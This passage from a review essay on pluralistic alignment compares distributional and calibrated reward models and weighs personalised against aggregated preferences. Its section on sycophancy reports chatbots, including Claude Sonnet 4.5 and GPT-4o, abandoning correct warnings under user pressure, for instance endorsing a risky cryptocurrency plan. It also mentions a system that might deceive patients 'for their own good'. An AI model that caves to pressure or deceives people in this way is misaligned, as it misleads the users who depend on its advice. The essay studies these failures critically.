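| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
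|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Earlier mean-and-spread model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-spread model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each rating | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model gained about 0.16 in AUROC on each dataset, and the new mean-and-spread model was as accurate as Bradley–Terry. But detection of strongly divided pairs is still weak. If the models' scores for divided and other pairs followed normal distributions with equal variance, then at an AUROC of 0.65, a threshold that caught 23% of the strongly divided pairs would also wrongly flag 10% of the others.

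Zhang and colleagues checked WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges other models' answers, by examining the 50 prompts that their own model rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some models had complied with a request that others refused, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied. Eight other prompts were ambiguous. In six of these, a model had responded with a clarifying question, and that response lost in five. The benchmark therefore penalises cautious models on prompts where people disagree about whether to be cautious.

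Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks, and suggest that developers could also remove divisive pairs from training or handle them separately. Removing the pairs would prevent the policy from learning only the majority's view, but it would discard the minority's choices. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a policy, so whether disagreement would affect a policy's answers depends on what developers do with the predicted spread. The spread shows that people disagree about an answer, but not who holds which view.

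### A small group of reward models that votes

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several reward models, each with a weight and its own consistent ranking of answers. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the models that rank A above B equals the share of people who prefer A. On the 3–2 pair, models with a total weight of 0.6 would rank A higher and the rest would rank B higher.

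Developers then train a separate policy for each reward model. If A and B are the only answers and each policy follows its reward model, a system that picks a policy at random according to the weights will produce A about 60% of the time, so the disagreement reaches the final answers. A single policy trained on a soft label of 0.6 might produce A 98% of the time. The system could also show users answers from several policies or let them choose a policy.

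Developers can use fewer reward models than there are people. If they could copy the preferences of k people chosen at random, the average squared error in the predicted vote share for a pair of responses would be at most 1/(4k), so with eight people the typical error would be no more than 18 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues similarly prove that the number of models needed grows in proportion to 1 divided by the squared error developers will accept. However, finding a perfectly calibrated set of models can be computationally intractable, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

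The practical method trains one reward model at a time. The first learns from the vote shares. If it ranks A above B on the 3–2 pair, it overstates A's support by 0.4, so the next model learns to rank B above A there. After adding each model, the method reweights all the models so that together they fit the vote shares as closely as possible.

Halpern and colleagues trained up to eight reward models on each of four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On new prompts, sets of two to four models usually predicted vote shares more accurately than any single model could if it had to assign 100% of the vote to one answer. That standard is easy to beat, because on the 3–2 pair such a model has a squared error of at least 0.16, while an ordinary reward model that predicts 60% has none. Halpern and colleagues didn't compare the sets with a reward model trained on soft labels.

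Halpern and colleagues also had each reward model rank 100 answers to a prompt. The rankings differed, so the set contained more than copies of one model. But the researchers didn't train the separate policies.

Developers can remove models with extreme preferences with a limited loss of calibration. A model counts as extreme if it disagrees with the population unusually often, so removing these models could also remove the views of a small minority.

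The method doesn't use annotator identifiers, so it can't show which people hold the preferences that a model represents. A model may even represent people who don't exist. Suppose everyone cares more about tone than length, and the population is as follows.

| Preference | Share of real people | Weight in a calibrated set |
|---|---|---|
| Formal and short | 20% | 60% |
| Formal and long | 40% | 0% |
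| Informal and short | 40% | 0% |
| Informal and long | 0% | 40% |

In both columns, 60% prefer a formal answer to an informal one, and 60% prefer the shorter of two answers with the same tone. The set is therefore perfectly calibrated on every pair. Yet a system that draws policies by weight would give long, informal answers, which nobody likes best, 40% of the time. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that matching the proportions on pairs doesn't guarantee matching them on larger sets of answers.

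*No Preference Left Behind* tries to preserve a group's range of views in a single policy. Its method estimates how common each belief is in the group and trains the policy on the preferences that go with each belief. In experiments with artificial opinions and real film reviews, the policy's mix of views moved closer to the group's during training, while ordinary DPO failed to match the group's mix. The final answers can therefore reflect disagreement without a separate policy for each view, but the method needs data showing which preferences go with which belief, and anonymous votes on pairs don't supply that.

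## Should a system follow the individual, the group or the whole population?

A policy that reproduces a group's mix of views could help someone forecasting a vote, but a person asking for advice may want an answer that fits their own priorities. Clustering, personalisation and voting methods differ partly because they serve different goals, so a method that succeeds at one can fail at another.

### Three aims

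*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things a model could do when people disagree. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

| Aim | What the model does | Test of success |
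|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents all three positions | The answer covers every position that people reasonably hold |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers from a stated perspective, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility | The answer follows faithfully from that perspective |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives the three positions in 50%, 30% and 20% of its answers | The shares match the residents' shares |

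The first aim takes its name from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. This aim suits requests for advice. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if some evidence supports it without settling the matter, or if large parts of the population agree with it. Someone has to decide how much support is enough, and a low threshold can make a fringe view look as credible as a widely held one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. An earlier system gathered views from several community-specific models and used another model to summarise them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several views.

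Clustering and personalisation are closest to steerable pluralism. Developers have to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as a nationality can lead the model to produce a stereotype.

Distributional pluralism suits simulated surveys. It is less useful to a resident who asks about car-free streets once, because that resident receives one position at random and may never learn of the others. A system that follows this approach also repeats harmful opinions in proportion to how many people hold them.

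Preference training seems to move models away from this third aim. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of Americans, measuring the distance between the shares choosing each answer, where 0 means the shares are identical. For the open model Gemma 7B, the distance was 0.36 before training to follow instructions and preferences and 0.52 afterwards. Almost every other model they tested showed the same pattern, though all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

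Halpern and colleagues propose a set of policies that could serve any of the three aims, depending on whether the system shows every policy's answer, picks the one that fits the user or draws one at random. Choosing between the aims therefore partly means deciding how to use the policies after training.

### Matching the population but not its groups

Anyone who claims that a model represents people also has to specify which people. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size and two options. In the first group 80% prefer A, and in the second 20% do. The model chooses A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% of the time for the second. It matches the whole population exactly, because half of all people prefer A and the model chooses A half the time, but within each group it is off by 60 percentage points.

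This error wouldn't matter for forecasting the overall result, but it would matter a great deal to the people using the system. Assuming everyone has a firm preference, we can compare five systems that use different information to choose an answer for each person.

| How the system chooses | How often people get the answer they prefer |
|---|---|
| At random, using the reversed group shares | 32% |
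| At random, using the population's shares | 50% |
| At random, using the correct group shares | 68% |
| Always the favourite of the person's group | 80% |
| Always the person's own favourite | 100% |

All five systems choose A exactly half of the time overall, so comparing them with the population's shares doesn't distinguish them. Even a system that uses the correct shares for each group gives almost a third of people an answer they don't want.

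Smaller groups would reveal more of these errors, but they contain fewer respondents, so their true shares are harder to estimate. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found only 29 that combined one of the three aims with evidence about a defined group of people. They treat personalisation as a related but separate problem, because showing that a system predicts one user's preferences doesn't show that it represents a population's disagreements, or vice versa.

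### The case for following the individual

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a model trained for the average user suits hardly anyone. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats, a model trained on their pooled preferences will learn to be direct. The mismatch grows when people differ in several ways. If users split 60–40 on directness, formality and length, and the three preferences are unrelated, a model that follows the majority on all three would fully suit only about 22% of them (0.6³).

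Gârbacea also argues that personalisation is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps some people and harms nobody. Those who want caveats would get them, and everyone else would still get direct answers. This is true if users can state what they want, but not if the system has to guess. If its guesses are right 75% of the time for everyone, people who want caveats get them 75% of the time instead of never, but the majority get direct answers only 75% of the time instead of always. A system could limit this loss by staying direct until it had strong evidence that a user wanted something else.

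A second argument for personalisation is that a pooled model can end up learning the preferences of a few paid annotators. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". In one OpenAI project, five contractors supplied half of the comparisons, and in one of Anthropic's, about 20 workers supplied 80%. On this view, developers already personalise their models to these annotators. Letting users provide the feedback would give each user more control, and give more influence to people unlike the annotators.

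How much users would gain is less certain. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised text generation. But in the tests on chatbot answers described earlier, personalised reward models usually beat a pooled model by a few points at most, partly because each person had made few choices.

### Agreement, profiling and harm to others

Following the individual can also mean telling people what they want to hear. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) cites evidence that annotators sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one that doesn't. A reward model that predicted such a person's choices perfectly would favour agreement, so more accurate personalisation could make the problem worse.

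Tests of distributional pluralism wouldn't detect that a system agrees with whatever each user says. Suppose residents are split 50–30–20 on car-free streets, and the system agrees with each resident's stated opinion. Its answers would have the same split, but nobody would hear an opposing view.

Vishwarupe and colleagues tested how two chatbots respond to pressure. They wrote 198 two-turn conversations in which a user makes a claim and then insists on it or expresses displeasure, without offering new evidence. To illustrate the method, they describe a user who plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The chatbot warns against this, the user calls it too cautious, and the chatbot endorses the plan.

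Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2% of the conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81.4% of a subset of 100. Three outside coders judged why the chatbots had changed position and found a good reason, such as a new argument, in 18.4% of Claude's revisions and 11.2% of GPT-4o's.

These figures show that the chatbots often gave way, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The second message never contained new evidence, so a chatbot could justify a revision only by supplying a new reason itself. A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so moving towards the user wasn't always a mistake. The coders also had to count a revision as giving way whenever its basis was unclear. Neither chatbot had learned an individual user's preferences, so the study doesn't show whether personalisation makes the problem worse.

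In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) also warn that users may see fewer views that challenge their own, which may make society more polarised if it happens to enough people. Another risk they discuss is that a system that infers a user's traits, or borrows from similar users, puts people into categories they haven't agreed to. Asking for explicit ratings requires less guessing, but they think it could do more to reinforce a user's existing biases. Gârbacea acknowledges that even style preferences can reveal political views or health conditions, so a user embedding may be sensitive although nobody entered any personal details.

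Much of this case relies on comparisons with social media and recommender systems, and Kirk and colleagues don't rank the risks by likelihood or severity. The safety tests of personalised reward models described earlier didn't cover echo chambers or profiling.

Gârbacea replies that pooled models also influence what people think. She cites a study in which the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question rose by nearly 70% after people had used language models extensively. She adds that many people don't want to be trapped in a filter bubble, and that a system could learn this preference along with their taste in answers. She proposes letting users inspect, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, and requiring the system to show them a range of views.

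Those measures protect the user, but a personalised answer may harm other people. Kirk and colleagues give the example of someone who adapts a model to write misogynistic comments for online forums. The user gets what they want, but the comments harm the women who read them.

Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control. The law sets the outer limit and rules out content such as child abuse material or incitement to genocide. Within that limit, each developer decides what its own models may do, so one company might allow "anti-woke" jokes and another might not. Users can adjust whatever remains, such as style and reading level. This leaves developers to judge the hardest cases, which are lawful requests that could harm someone else.

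### When one answer has to serve everyone

Some decisions can't vary from person to person. A city either expands its car-free streets or doesn't, and a website needs one rule for removing comments. For these cases, Sorensen and colleagues suggest a form of jury learning that uses an explicit formula to combine the jurors' estimated values. The formula can give everyone equal weight or favour the people who are worst off.

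A shared answer can still draw on models of individuals. Researchers at DeepMind trained a language model to write statements that people with different opinions could support. Kirk and colleagues explain that the researchers first trained a reward model to predict which statement each person would prefer, then combined the predictions with a formula. According to Sorensen and colleagues, participants preferred the resulting statements to any that a single person had written.

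Behaving the same way for everyone can also have advantages, even where a system could answer each user differently. If every user has a different model, regulators and outside researchers will find it harder to check how the system behaves or to hold its developer responsible. Gârbacea answers that style can vary while standards of accuracy and safety stay the same. Halpern and colleagues compromise by keeping their set of reward models small, partly to avoid echo chambers, though a user could still pick the policy that always agrees with them.

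### Should every preference count?

All three aims start from people's preferences. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object that some widely held preferences aren't worth reproducing. They cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. A model that matched this distribution would endorse hitting children in about three answers out of ten.

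They argue that a system should aim for competence, which they define as solving the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The system can't trade these limits for user satisfaction, but within them it should adapt its language and style to the user and help with choices between legitimate values, such as economic growth and conservation. They say honesty has to be a fixed limit because a system judged only by outcomes might learn to deceive people for their own good, for example by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it.

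Critics could reply that this floor is a product of one culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that their view comes from a tradition, but argue that each part of the floor can be tested without relying on what people prefer. For instance, accuracy can be tested against the facts, and honesty by checking whether a system's statements match its own estimates.

That reply works best for accuracy. It is less clear whether the floor excludes some of the preferences developers most want to exclude. Hitting children at home is lawful in over 130 jurisdictions, so a lawfulness requirement alone doesn't rule out endorsing it. A competent adviser could tell parents that physical punishment harms children's development, but a parent who thinks discipline matters more than the harm disagrees about values as well as facts. Developers would need to adopt and openly defend a further principle, such as protecting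 people who have no say in the decision.

### Length, factual errors and refusals

These positions conflict less over some disagreements than others. When people disagree about the length of an answer, the case for following the individual is strong, because nobody else is affected. Gârbacea and Kazeev and Phan both include such matters of style in what a system should adapt, and Kirk and colleagues would leave them to users. The other two aims of pluralistic alignment make little sense here. Showing a short and a long version together produces a long answer. If 60% of people prefer short answers and the system randomly gives short answers 60% of the time, people get the length they prefer 52% of the time, compared with 60% if every answer is short. A group average is useful mainly as a starting point for new users.

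An answer with a factual error is still wrong, however many people prefer it. Gârbacea and Kazeev and Phan agree that accuracy should be the same for everyone. Sorensen and colleagues separate questions with a verifiable answer from those with several reasonable ones, so Overton pluralism doesn't require a model to present a known falsehood as one view among many. A model that simulates a survey should still predict how many people believe the falsehood.

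Votes for an inaccurate answer may still contain useful information, because some annotators may have chosen it for its clarity. Developers can correct the error and keep the clearer style. They should also check that the question has only one right answer, since two dates for Malaysia's independence can both be correct.

Whether to refuse a request is the hardest of the three, because a system can't both comply and refuse, and the right choice depends on who would bear the consequences. Kazeev and Phan treat refusal as a last resort, since it breaks none of their limits but leaves the user's problem unsolved. They would let a system write a persuasive sales pitch, but not invent a customer's testimonial. A developer's rules can leave more room for individual settings where the main risk is to the user, or where people differ over whether a joke is offensive.

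Preference data is a poor guide to handling requests that could harm someone else. Suppose a user asks for a fake testimonial and every annotator prefers the answer that supplies it. Pooled, clustered and personalised models would all learn to score that answer higher, and it would win any vote. But the customers the testimonial would deceive took no part in the comparison, so even a unanimous preference gives the developers no good reason to let the system comply.
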